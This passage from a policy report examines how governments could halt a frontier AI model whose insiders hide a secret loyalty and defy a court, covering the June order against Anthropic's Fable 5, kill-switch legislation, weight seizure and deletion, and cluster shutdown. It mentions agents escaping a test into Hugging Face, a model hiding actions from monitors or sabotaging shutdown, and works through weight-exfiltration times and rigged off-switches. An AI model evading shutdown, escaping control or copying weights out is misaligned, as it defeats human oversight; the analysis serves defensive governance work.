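The June order is strong evidence that the American government can get a hosted model off the market within hours if the developer obeys. A hosted model runs on computers the developer controls and answers customers over the internet. The order also shows that a government would try this, which some people had doubted. Mowshowitz wrote in *The Once and Future Fable #2* that safety advocates had hardly dared to propose such a step, and that nobody could now dismiss an idea by insisting that "the government will never do [X]".

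The episode is much weaker evidence about a company like Acme. Anthropic's own staff switched off access using permissions they already had, so no marshal had to enter a data centre and no outside engineer had to work out how the service ran. "The government said stop, and Anthropic stopped," Burnside wrote, but stopping was Anthropic's decision. Anthropic announced that it was complying in the same statement in which it called the order a misunderstanding and disputed the facts behind it.

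Lutnick's order also required much less than the court's order in the Acme case would. It restricted who could use the models but did not require Anthropic to surrender or delete the weights. Rozenshtein points out that the weights of a model served in this way never leave the developer's servers. A working copy of Fable 5 must have been running somewhere during the suspension, because CAISI's researchers tested the model with both the old safeguards and the new ones, and the new ones did not exist until after the shutdown. This was consistent with the order. But while anyone could see that the public service was offline, an outsider would have had no easy way to tell whether Anthropic was also using the models in secret.

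Timing is another difference. If the 1 p.m. call took place as Anthropic's source described, the company had about nine hours' warning before users lost access. Anthropic used that time to argue with officials, but Acme's insiders could have used it to copy the weights.

The way the problem was discovered is more encouraging for the state. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic and supplied its computers, so a company's dependence on others can give the government informants as well as leverage. However, Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by prompting the model, and prompting might not reveal a well-made secret loyalty.

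The threat of penalties would also be less likely to deter insiders who had decided to seize power. Anthropic wanted to sell shares, keep its foreign researchers and get its product back on the market. Someone in the position of Forethought's imagined chief executive might care about none of these, and would lose more by obeying. People who think the state would prevail can reply that he would still need electricity. That is a better argument than the June order, but it depends on physically shutting down a cluster, which nobody attempted at Anthropic.

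The government also had limited patience for keeping the models off. Rozenshtein thought it wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. Legion's lawsuit suggests that customers were another source of pressure. They had done nothing wrong but were losing money, and Legion, the one that went to court, sued the government. In the Acme case, the customers would include hospitals, and some might ask the judge to leave the model running until they found a replacement.

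### The danger of a power this strong

If a government can switch off any model, it may do so for bad reasons. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* about "politically unfavored actors" having to pull models off the global market late on a Friday to satisfy certain people in an administration. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI.

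Some of the facts support these critics. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic when it issued the order, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated it. Officials complained to Axios about the company's attitude as well as its safeguards. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that if Anthropic couldn't make its models impossible to jailbreak, the solution might be a change of attitude so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required.

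The administration says it acted reluctantly and for security reasons. A White House official told Axios that the dispute with the Department of War was completely unrelated and that "our hands were tied". According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model and had put its consumer product ahead of safety. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

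Mowshowitz's defence is more persuasive because he thinks the government was wrong on the facts. He says there was no jailbreak, only a request to "fix this code". He still believes the White House "absolutely needs the ability" to have a model like Fable 5 taken offline for a good reason, and that it should get some deference when it asserts an emergency.

Anthropic's position is similar. In its statement on the order, the company supported a government power to block unsafe deployments, provided that it was part of a transparent and fair statutory process. Amodei had made the same case earlier that month in an essay that Rozenshtein quotes, and had asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein wants Congress to write the standards and the procedure.

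Such safeguards would make the power harder to abuse, but some would slow its use. A hearing before the shutdown would protect an honest developer from a vindictive official, but it would also forewarn Acme's insiders. The temporary restraining order is an existing compromise, because a judge must approve it but can do so without warning the other side. The government did not need a judge's approval to impose the controls on Fable 5, which lasted 18 days.

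## The view that enforcement works only if it is prepared in advance

American officials improvised the June order from export-control law, and it took effect because Anthropic's staff carried it out. Perez argues that governments should build the legal machinery for stopping AI systems before they need it. If he is right, nobody can say in general whether insiders or the state would win, because that depends on what people outside the company can do when the order arrives. He is mostly concerned with AI systems that resist being stopped and with harms that nobody has the power to stop, so applying his ideas to executives who defy a judge takes some inference.

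### Four questions to settle beforehand

Perez looks at how engineers and lawmakers learned to stop escalators, chemical plants and railways. He concludes that any arrangement for stopping a machine has to settle what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts.

There are at least six places to intervene in an agentic AI system: the model, its connections to other software, the server running the program that directs it, the servers running the model, the chips, and the electricity supply. A halt at one place can leave work going on at another. If a cloud provider cut off Acme's model, payments that a bank's agent had already ordered would still go through. The insiders probably don't control all six places, which helps the court. But Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none in force that covers the servers, the chips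 or the power supply.

In the Acme case, the court has the right to stop the model, but the insiders control the means of doing so. EU law can widen this gap. Under the AI Act, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties, although the original developer may still be the only one able to halt it. For example, a bank that sold Acme's loan-screening system under its own name could have a duty to correct or withdraw it but no access to Acme's cluster.

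Anyone can see that somebody is trapped on an escalator, but evidence that an AI system should be stopped is harder to get. Perez complains that AI laws often leave the company to judge whether it has reached the threshold for stopping, and Acme's insiders would never judge that it had. In the hypothetical case, the employee's report avoids this problem, but the court accepts it only after hearing the evidence. A rule written beforehand could list the grounds for a short emergency halt, such as failing an independent examiner's test.

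The last question is what authority people like that employee should have. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to give every employee the authority to recommend a shutdown for safety reasons, and to give the operator in charge of a unit the authority to order one. AI law relies much more on what the developer reports. A hospital might be the first to notice that Acme's model was behaving oddly. If the model were part of a high-risk system, the EU's AI Act would require the hospital to suspend its own use and notify others, but would give it no say in whether the system kept running elsewhere. Perez wants the authorities to be required to investigate when such a customer presents credible evidence, and to give a reasoned decision by a deadline.

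### How often anything stops a harmful system

Perez's incident study is the main evidence that these arrangements are missing. It draws on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Perez used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his coding rules, then had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently code the other 1,400. He excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or 80 per cent.

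In the 241 cases where something did stop it, the most common reason was a decision by a private organisation (76 cases), usually the system's developer or operator. Acme's insiders would withhold this kind of stop. Government agencies accounted for 58 cases, courts for 41, platforms or cloud providers for 34, and technical cut-offs inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, for 32.

Perez found no case in which stopping the system was impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 cases, somebody could have stopped it and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible but nobody had created the legal power for it (506 cases) or built the technology (126). For agentic systems, the technology was usually what was missing (30 of 35 cases). Those 30 cases seem only partly relevant to a company that runs on AI agents, because 15 were vehicles, 8 were robots and only 6 were software agents.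 One of the robots was a security machine that ran into a small child in a shopping mall in 2016 because it couldn't recognise the danger in time, which has little to do with a cluster whose owners refuse to shut it down.

The 80 per cent figure also needs care, because the database contains only publicly reported incidents, and a system that its operator quietly switched off in time is less likely to appear there. The two models could also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed five. The finding about agentic systems depends on the coding of how autonomous each system was, which he counts among the least reliable parts of the study, and he had not planned that breakdown when he registered his hypotheses. The study supports the claim that many AI systems lack either the technology or the legal power needed to stop them, since one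 or the other was missing in about half of the cases. It can't show that preparing either in advance would defeat a defiant owner, because it doesn't compare prepared cases with unprepared ones.

### Preparing the halt and the return

Perez would require whoever controls each of the six places to keep the ability to halt the system there, and to use it when ordered. He would also give a public agency emergency power over the companies that supply computing and host models. Each order would state its reasons, name the activity to stop, and expire after a short period unless the agency showed it was still needed. A plan made before the model went into service would bind everyone whose help was needed to halt it.

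Under some of his proposals, hospitals, banks and utilities that depend on the model would have to be able to provide a minimum service without it, such as triaging patients or authorising payments. The supervising agency would need a similar plan, so that it could act without using the systems it might have to stop. This addresses the step in the argument drawn from Forethought where the enforcers already rely on the insiders' model, because an agency that can work with telephones and paper for a week is harder to paralyse.

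Perez looks to aviation for what happens after a halt. In March 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration barred American airlines from flying it. The order took effect at once, before investigators had established the cause, and let only aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. It set no date for the fleet's return. The agency lifted the order in November 2020, after specifying the corrections every aircraft needed before it could fly again. The return also required new pilot training and recertification.

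A court could treat Acme's model in a similar way. The model would stay off until an independent examiner was satisfied that the secret loyalty was gone, and might then return to a few low-risk customers before the hospitals and agencies got it back. Acme's shareholders and ordinary staff would have a reason to cooperate, because they would recover their product only by proving that it is safe, but the insiders would have much less reason. Someone could also copy the model in an afternoon and run the copy in secret, which is not possible with an airliner.

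### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill before Congress would require some of this preparation. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. Lieu's office pointed to two recent events in its announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Commerce Department had "awkwardly" used an export law against Anthropic's models, and OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

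The bill applies to a company that operates an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. A company as widely used as Acme would probably qualify.

It is less clear whether the kill switch bill would cover a model that the insiders keep for themselves. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the covered systems as those that companies offer to third parties. But the bill's text makes this a condition for covering the company, so a developer that qualified by selling one model might also need an off-switch for another that it used only internally. Forethought's argument suggests that the internal model could be the more dangerous of the two, so Congress would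 do well to clarify whether the requirement applies to it.

A covered company would have to keep the technical ability to:

- stop the model from producing answers;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use;
- shut the system down.

The department would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. It would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. An earlier version could keep Acme's hospital customers running, as long as the insiders had not put the backdoor in it too.

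The secretary of homeland security can order a halt, but must act through the department's cybersecurity agency and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. No judge has to approve the order. The company must preserve the weights and operating data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or similar means. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force in the meantime, and the request fails if the department does not answer within five days. The company may also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

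The secretary can use this power only after a "covered incident", and the definition fits runaway AI better than disloyal executives. It includes mass harm from conduct that a developer or operator did not intend, and a model's pursuit of a goal they did not intend. Acme's executives could reply that they intended everything their model did. The definition also includes a model hiding its intentions or actions from a monitoring mechanism, which a secret loyalty might well involve, and sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction. The definition doesn't specify who has to commit the sabotage, so defying the court might itself allow the secretary to issue an order. The definition excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* pointed out that an event identical to the Hugging Face breach would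 apparently not count.

Even where the definition fits, the secretary's order goes to the developer. Perez notes that the bill does not reach computing providers, and sets neither a time limit on an order nor conditions for resuming service. If Acme ignored the order, the department could fine it up to 20 million dollars a day, or about 7.3 billion dollars a year. That would be more than fourteen times the model's annual revenue for a company that only just met the bill's revenue threshold, but roughly a tenth of annual revenue for a company that takes in 70 billion dollars. Most boards would want to avoid such a fine, but insiders who expected to gain control of a government might consider it cheap. The department would first have to give notice and offer a hearing, and the fine would fall on the company rather than on the executives personally. The department could also refer the case to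 the attorney general, who could ask a federal court for other relief, but the government already had those tools in the Acme case.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the session.

### Evaluators inside the company

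An off-switch is of little use if nobody outside the company knows there is a reason to use it. In September 2026, Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside frontier developers, with the same access as employees and a right to publish what they find. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI followed. Perez points out that the arrangement is voluntary and rests on contract rather than law.

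Evaluators could help the Acme court a lot before the insiders openly defied it. They might notice unexplained training data or hear from a worried engineer. They could supply the sworn facts a judge needs to issue a temporary restraining order without notice. They could also tell a receiver how the cluster worked and where the company normally kept its backups. But employee-level access might not be enough, since Forethought expects a company could hide its most dangerous capabilities from most of its employees.

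Once Acme defied the order, its executives could cancel the evaluators' passwords and have security walk them out. This would breach Acme's contract, but that would be unlikely to deter executives who were already in contempt of court. The evaluators could still publish what they knew and testify about it, and the government would learn from their removal that something was wrong. But they couldn't shut anything down, and they would have no better view of the cluster than other outsiders.

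Perez would go further and give outside evaluators enforceable rights to inspect models, contest the company's findings and get answers from the supervising authority. These rights would make it harder for a company to refuse access, but an evaluator who was refused would still need someone else to obtain it for them.

### Who builds the switch, and who holds it

The general case for preparation is hard to refute, because its supporters can blame any failure on too little preparation. It has to be judged on particular measures. A legal duty to keep an off-switch has an obvious weakness, because the insiders may be the ones who build the switch. Volkswagen's managers and engineers programmed diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. Acme's engineers could similarly build a switch that cut off every customer during an inspection while another copy of the model kept running on machines the inspectors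 didn't know about. The AI Kill Switch Act does not expressly require anyone to test the switch before an emergency, although the department could investigate.

Outsiders can also tamper with safety equipment. Perez describes malware found in 2017 at a Saudi petrochemical plant, designed to reprogram the controllers meant to shut the plant down safely. Investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Perez concludes that the means of stopping an AI agent, and of checking who gave the command, should work independently of the agent. At Acme, they would also have to work independently of its executives.

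One way to achieve this is to give the government its own switch, but officials could misuse it. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Thierer said the bill was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve a future emergency. He also expects companies to do no more than the legal standard requires, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". His first worry is hard to dismiss after the June order, and it applies even more to a switch that officials could operate without the company's help. Perez's expiry dates and prompt review would limit the damage from a bad order, but only if the government obeyed the courts.

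Dividing control among several bodies is a better answer, though its success depends heavily on how they share it. If any one of them can halt the model, the insiders can't block a halt, but a single corrupt official can cause one. Requiring all of them to agree stops the official from acting alone, but lets the insiders block a halt by winning over one holder. A rule that any two of three can halt the model avoids both problems. If the holders were Acme, its cloud provider and a regulator, the provider and the regulator could halt the model without Acme, but the regulator could not do so alone. The rule fails if the insiders control the provider, or if the model also runs on a cluster that only Acme can operate. Chips with built-in off-switches might help in the second case.

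Having more holders also means there are more people to impersonate. Perez cites an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's. The holders must also be obliged to act. The companies and internet bodies that worked together to contain the Conficker worm, which began spreading in 2008, were volunteers, and one participant recalled that nobody could force them to do anything, "because they'd quit".

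People also fail to use switches that work. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and got caught in the steps. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding passengers about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody used the stop within about two minutes, though two accidents don't prove that the campaign worked. Pilots, who are much better trained, have a similar problem. They are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3 per cent of those cases.

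This is a reason to rehearse a halt. Perez wants institutions to test whether they can restore essential records from offline copies, but he does not propose full rehearsals. A rehearsal might have revealed before June that Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones. It could also show a hospital which of its systems stop working when the model is unavailable. But if Acme's engineers ran the rehearsal, it would show only that they could halt the model when they wanted to. A useful rehearsal would exclude them and test whether the cloud provider and the regulator could halt the model without their help.

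## Can authorities take the weights or make sure they are gone?

The court ordered Acme to surrender every copy of its model, but "seizing the weights" can mean three different things. The government may want a copy it can run, so that experts can study the secret loyalty. It may want to deprive the insiders of their copies, or it may want proof that no copy remains anywhere. The government could achieve one of these goals without the others. A readable backup would let the experts study the model, but the insiders could still use their own copies. A fire at a data centre might destroy every copy, but the court would have no way of knowing that it had.

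The goals can also conflict. Experts need the model to work out what the backdoor does, so a court that wants the model gone has to keep a copy for a while, and the government must guard that copy.

### What agents get when they take the machines

A careful company encrypts its stored weights, which means scrambling them so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read them. The company usually keeps the key somewhere else, often in a device that releases it only to approved machines. While the model is running, the servers normally hold the weights in readable form in their working memory, but that memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. Agents who unplug the servers and take them away may therefore be left with drives that nobody can read without the key.

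To get a usable copy of the weights, agents would have to copy them from a running machine or find the encryption key. Copying them from a running machine requires an administrator's account and someone who knows how Acme divides the model among its chips. Trying every possible key is hopeless if Acme has used modern encryption properly, so agents would need to find a mistake, such as a weak password or a key left in an email. They would also need the software that runs the model, which Acme stores separately from the weights.

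Seizing or deleting every copy of the weights at one site leaves copies elsewhere working, and ordinary business arrangements may have put some of those outside Acme. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), which is about privacy tests under European data-protection guidelines, counts model weights among the releases that nobody can withdraw, whether the developer publishes them or shares them with a known partner. Someone who has the weights can query the model without limit and inspect its internals, whereas a customer of an online service gets a limited number of answers.

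### How quickly a copy can leave

Suppose Acme's model has one trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each stored in two bytes. The weights then take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A network link that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second would move them in just under 27 minutes. If a judge gave Acme's lawyers an hour's notice of a hearing, the insiders could send out two full copies before it began.

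This assumes that the link has no other traffic, that the drives at both ends can keep up, and that no alarm or speed limit interferes. The model's size is also an assumption, since frontier developers often keep theirs secret. Storing each parameter in one byte would halve the time. A cap on outgoing traffic would make much more difference, because at 100 megabits a second the same file would take almost two days, and somebody might notice. But Acme's insiders decide who can lift the cap, and it would not stop an engineer from copying the file onto a portable drive and walking out with it. The insiders may also have copied the file months earlier, when nobody was suspicious, in which case the link's speed doesn't matter.

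### The chance of finding every copy

Suppose ten copies exist, and investigators have a 95 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. Their chance of finding all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent, so they would miss at least one copy about 40 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding all ten, they would need about a 99.5 per cent chance of finding each one.

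A real search could go better or worse than this calculation suggests. The chances of finding each copy are unlikely to be independent, because a complete record of file transfers could lead investigators to all ten, while a gap in the record could hide several. Some copies would also be harder to find than others. If nine were in ordinary places and an insider had hidden the tenth so well that investigators had only an even chance of finding it, the chance of finding all ten would fall to just under 32 per cent. The calculation also assumes that nobody makes another copy during the search and that there are ten copies to begin with. Investigators would not know the real number, so after finding ten they could not tell whether to keep looking.

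### What police have learned from cryptocurrency

Police already have experience with bitcoin, an asset controlled by a secret number called a private key. Anyone who has the key to a wallet can spend the bitcoin in it, but officers who seize the owner's computer without the key cannot.

In Germany, police confiscated more than 1,700 bitcoin from a man who had secretly installed software on other people's computers to mine it. According to Inquirer Technology's *Police seize $60 million of bitcoin! Now, where's the password?*, he served his full sentence without revealing the password, and the police repeatedly failed to crack it. "Perhaps he doesn't know," the prosecutor said. The Block's *German police can't access $68 million worth of seized bitcoin* (2021) reported that the authorities had made sure he could not access the money either, though it was not clear how. If they were right,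 neither he nor the authorities could use the bitcoin.

In 2019 Irish police seized 12 wallets containing 6,000 bitcoin in an operation against Clifton Collins, a cannabis grower. He had hidden the codes in a fishing-rod case, and told police that he never saw it again after a break-in. The Irish Times' *Gardaí open €30m bitcoin virtual wallet* (2026) reported that the police had opened one of the 12, which held 500 bitcoin, with technical help and decryption resources from Europol, the EU's police agency. During the delay, the 12 wallets rose in value from 53 million euros to 360 million. But if a court took seven years to unlock Acme's model, the model would be long obsolete, and the hospitals would have needed their software repaired well before then.

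Bitcoin is also easier to take away from its owner than a model is. A public ledger records every payment, so once police have the key, they can move the coins to their own wallet, and the suspect's copy of the key no longer controls them. Models have no such ledger, so the government's copy of Acme's weights and the insiders' copy would both work.

Seizure also makes new insiders of the officials who look after what the government has taken. Paul Chowles, an officer of Britain's National Crime Agency, worked on extracting cryptocurrency from devices that investigators had seized in a case about an illegal online market. He later transferred 50 bitcoin out of a confiscated wallet and was sentenced to five and a half years, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Ex-NCA officer ordered to repay more than £1.8m following Bitcoin theft*. The authorities recovered 30 of the coins. Copying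 Acme's weights could be harder to notice than stealing bitcoin, because the government's file would remain unchanged. The court should have its experts examine the model on a machine with no outside connection and keep the number of people with access small.

### Forcing someone to decrypt

If the police can't break the encryption, a judge might order somebody at Acme to unlock the files. In the United States, such orders are limited by the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to testify against themselves. Entering a password can count as testimony because it reveals that the person knows the password and probably controls what it protects. In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court found that handing over documents was not protected testimony where the government already knew what the act would reveal. State courts have disagreed on how this applies to passwords.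 In *Commonwealth v. Jones* (2019), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed an order to unlock a phone if prosecutors could prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant knew the password. In *Commonwealth v. Davis*, also in 2019, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court refused to let prosecutors compel a suspect to reveal his computer password.

Acme itself would have a weaker objection than its engineers. Companies have no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, and under *Braswell v. United States* (1988) a person who holds a company's records must produce them even if they incriminate him. A judge would probably apply that rule to a key written on paper in Acme's safe, but it is less clear whether he would apply it to a passphrase that exists only in an engineer's memory. Prosecutors could remove the engineer's constitutional objection by granting him immunity, but they could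 not then use what he revealed, or evidence derived from it, to convict him. The government might accept that limit if it cared more about the model than about convicting one engineer.

Other countries are stricter. Britain, for example, can imprison people who refuse a lawful demand for a decryption key, for up to two years in most cases and five in cases involving national security or child indecency. But the threat of prison has the same limits as contempt, and decryption gives the government access only to the copy it has already found. An insider could hand over the key to that copy and keep another hidden elsewhere.

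### Orders to delete a model

The FTC's deletion orders avoid the problem of seizure by making the company destroy its own models. The agency's settlement with Everalbum appears to have been the first to require deletion of models as well as the data behind them, according to Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021). The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy any model or algorithm it had developed, even partly, with biometric information from users of its Ever app, and to confirm the destruction in a sworn statement.

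The order let Everalbum keep material that another law or court order required it to preserve, such as evidence in a lawsuit. The company had to describe anything it kept for this reason and cite the duty to preserve it. Once that duty ended, it had 30 days to swear that it had destroyed the material. A similar clause would suit Acme because its model is the main evidence against its own executives, though the court would presumably want someone else to hold the preserved copy.

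The FTC had other ways to check compliance besides the sworn statement. It could demand further sworn reports and records on ten days' notice, interview anyone connected with the company who agreed to talk, and send representatives posing as customers. Everalbum also had to keep all the records needed to show it had complied. With these powers, the FTC might catch a company still selling a product based on a model it was supposed to have deleted, but would be much less likely to find a copy on an unused drive.

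The Rite Aid order also covered copies outside the company. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) gave the pharmacy chain 45 days to delete customers' photos and videos from its facial-recognition system, along with any models derived from them. Within 60 days, Rite Aid also had to identify every third party, apart from government entities, that had received any of this material. It had to tell each recipient to delete the material, demand written confirmation, and pass the replies to the FTC. The order could not make every recipient answer truthfully, and it depended on Rite Aid knowing who the recipients were.

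Both companies consented to their orders, and neither deletion clause required an outside expert to search the company's storage. Omitting this requirement may have been sensible for Rite Aid, which could still run its pharmacies without facial recognition, but Acme would be giving up its main product. Even with Rite Aid, there was reason to be cautious about relying on consent. The FTC alleged that the company had violated a 2010 order by failing to maintain a proper information-security programme, which Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied.

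If the court replaced Acme's executives with a receiver, a more honest person would sign the statement. But the receiver would know only what he could learn from the records and the remaining employees. He could truthfully swear that he had deleted every copy he knew about, and the court would still have to decide how much to rely on his statement. The court would also have to specify whether the order covered models that Acme had derived from the banned one.

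### Why nobody can prove that the last copy is gone

Cryptographers have looked for a proof of deletion that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty, but no general proof is possible for ordinary digital data. Broadbent and Islam's *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019) explains why by comparing an encrypted file with a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe unopened can no longer read what is inside, but someone who returns the file may have kept a copy that he can read if he later gets the key. He could still provide any certificate of deletion the owner asked for. *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020) points out that such a certificate could show only that he had deleted one copy.

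Better software cannot solve this, because the owner sees only what the other party sends back, which looks the same whether or not that party has kept a copy. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) states that a malicious storage server can always copy an encrypted file without the owner detecting it. This would be even easier for Acme's insiders, because they already have the key.

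Quantum physics makes it possible in principle to prove that data has been deleted, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Broadbent and Islam showed how to encrypt a message in quantum form so that the recipient can prove he has given up any chance of reading it, even if he later learns the key. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) extends the idea to a server that computes on encrypted data and then proves it has deleted the data, but the server must be a quantum computer. Neither scheme would help with Acme's model. Acme trained it on ordinary chips and has had it in readable form from the beginning, so the insiders could have copied it at any time.

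### Showing that one device is empty

A more modest proof is possible for a single device. In a proof of secure erasure, the device shows an examiner that it has wiped its memory. One way is to fill the memory with other data. Suppose a server has 4 terabytes of storage in total. The examiner sends it 4 terabytes of random data, which can't be compressed, and then asks questions that the server can answer only if it has kept all of that data. A server that still held the 2 terabytes of weights would have room for only half the random data and would soon give a wrong answer.

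The proof works only if the examiner knows how much memory the device has. If there were an extra drive inside the case, the server could keep the weights there and still answer every question. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) note in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* that a device can also trivially defeat these protocols by having another machine work out the answers. Most earlier software-only designs therefore assumed that the device was cut off from the network during the test. Bursuc and colleagues developed three protocols that they proved secure even when the device has outside helpers, as long as communication with the helpers is relatively slow. That condition is more realistic for a small sensor than for a server in a data centre, where networks are built to be fast. An examiner at Acme would probably have to disconnect the server from everything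 else first.

Deletion is also hard to confirm because flash memory, which most modern servers use, often keeps old data after software has marked them as deleted. *Security of IoT Device* (2022), a study of flash memory in household and industrial gadgets, concludes that the most reliable way to check a deletion is to read every physical block of the chip, but does not recommend doing so because the time and cost would be enormous. If a court had the drives, it could have them shredded. That would be more convincing than any protocol, but the weights could still be on a drive the court had never found.

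### How much a leftover copy is worth

These difficulties matter less if the insiders can't do much with the copy they keep. To use the weights, they would need computers to run them, engineers to keep the software working, and further training to keep the model competitive as other developers released better ones. They would have trouble getting any of these while evading a court. They would also lose the hospitals and banks that had made the model's secret loyalty useful, since the model can't influence decisions in organisations that have stopped using it.

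Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give some support to this. They propose AI chips with a built-in processor that lets others verify claims about what the chip has done. They expect some people would still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, but think this probably wouldn't prevent the system from being used to govern the most powerful models. If that is right, authorities who controlled the large clusters could tolerate a few missing copies of the weights.

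In the same report, however, Aarne and Petrie caution that an attacker might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model from such a system, and only a few to break rules about how people use or retrain one. The value of a leftover copy therefore depends on what the insiders want to do with it. It would be a poor basis for a service with millions of customers, but it might be enough for a hacking campaign. It might also be valuable to a foreign government with its own clusters and engineers, and the insiders would need only the 2 terabytes of weights to make the sale.

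The order against Acme, then, should probably aim to get one usable copy for the experts and make the remaining copies hard to run at scale. Depriving the insiders of every copy is probably the wrong standard, because no court could confirm that it had done so. The narrower aim would protect the hospitals, though it would not protect anyone from a buyer abroad.

### A tested inventory

Testing an inventory of all copies would show better than further argument how well authorities could seize the weights or confirm that they are gone. Physical equipment is easier to count than copies of a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors use unique identifiers to check that every AI chip in a data centre is present, and estimates that this could be ready in less than a year. According to the paper, chip theft is probably much easier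 to prevent than weight theft. Copies of a model have no serial numbers, so an inventory would have to record when each copy was made, who made it, where the file went, and who had the key.

Acme's insiders could falsify a record that only Acme kept, so a cloud provider or another outsider would have to keep a second record, starting well before any dispute. If that outsider also held the encryption key, it could refuse to unlock stored copies, or destroy the key and make all of them unreadable at once. Neither step would affect a readable copy that an engineer had already taken, and Acme needs readable weights whenever it trains or runs the model.

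An independent team could test the inventory by having trusted engineers make marked copies of a harmless file as large as the real model, hide them as well as they can, and count how many the investigators find. The investigators would have to find about 600 test copies in a row to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they find at least 99.5 per cent of copies, which is roughly the rate needed in the ten-copy example. Even then, real insiders might hide their copies better than the engineers did. No frontier developer is known to have published the results of such a test, so there is no measured figure to replace the 95 per cent used in the example.

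## Can authorities shut down the computers?

If the court can't find every copy of Acme's weights, it can still try to stop the computers that run them. Computers are easier to find than files, and cutting their power stops them. The main difficulty is stopping one model while leaving everything else running.

### Who can stop a cluster

Acme's own engineers can shut down a model most precisely, by ending only the processes that run it and leaving the rest of the cluster running. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 this way in June. But the insiders control the accounts that Acme's engineers would use to do this.

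If Acme rents its computers, the cloud provider can suspend its account. The provider's staff control the underlying machines, so they don't need Acme's passwords. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers enforce rules by restricting a customer's access or disabling a system that breaks them. It suggests that providers could probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much computing the customer has used, from data they mostly collect already. To learn finer details, such as what data the customer trained on, providers would need access to its code and data. A provider could therefore stop everything Acme runs, but it might struggle to tell the disloyal model from an older, safe version that the hospitals could keep using.

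A network company can disconnect the site from the internet. Customers would immediately lose access to the model, but the cluster would keep running and could continue training a successor. A power company can stop the chips, but not immediately, because data centres normally have batteries and generators that take over when the grid fails. The utility might also want time to prepare, since suddenly losing a very large customer can disturb the grid.

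Officials can also enter the building and switch off the power themselves. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper on enforcing international AI agreements, treats complete shutdown as a reliable last resort because the operator of a monitored facility can cut power to all its chips from a single point. The paper assumes that inspectors already have access to the site. Deputies arriving at Acme for the first time would need an electrician to find that point, but an electrician is much easier to hire than someone who understands Acme's software.

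### Rented and owned computers

The number of outside companies that could help a court depends on who owns the computers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), as updated on 6 November, ranks New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment. Amazon supplies the computers there to Anthropic. Colossus 2 is second with about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene is third with about 824. Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

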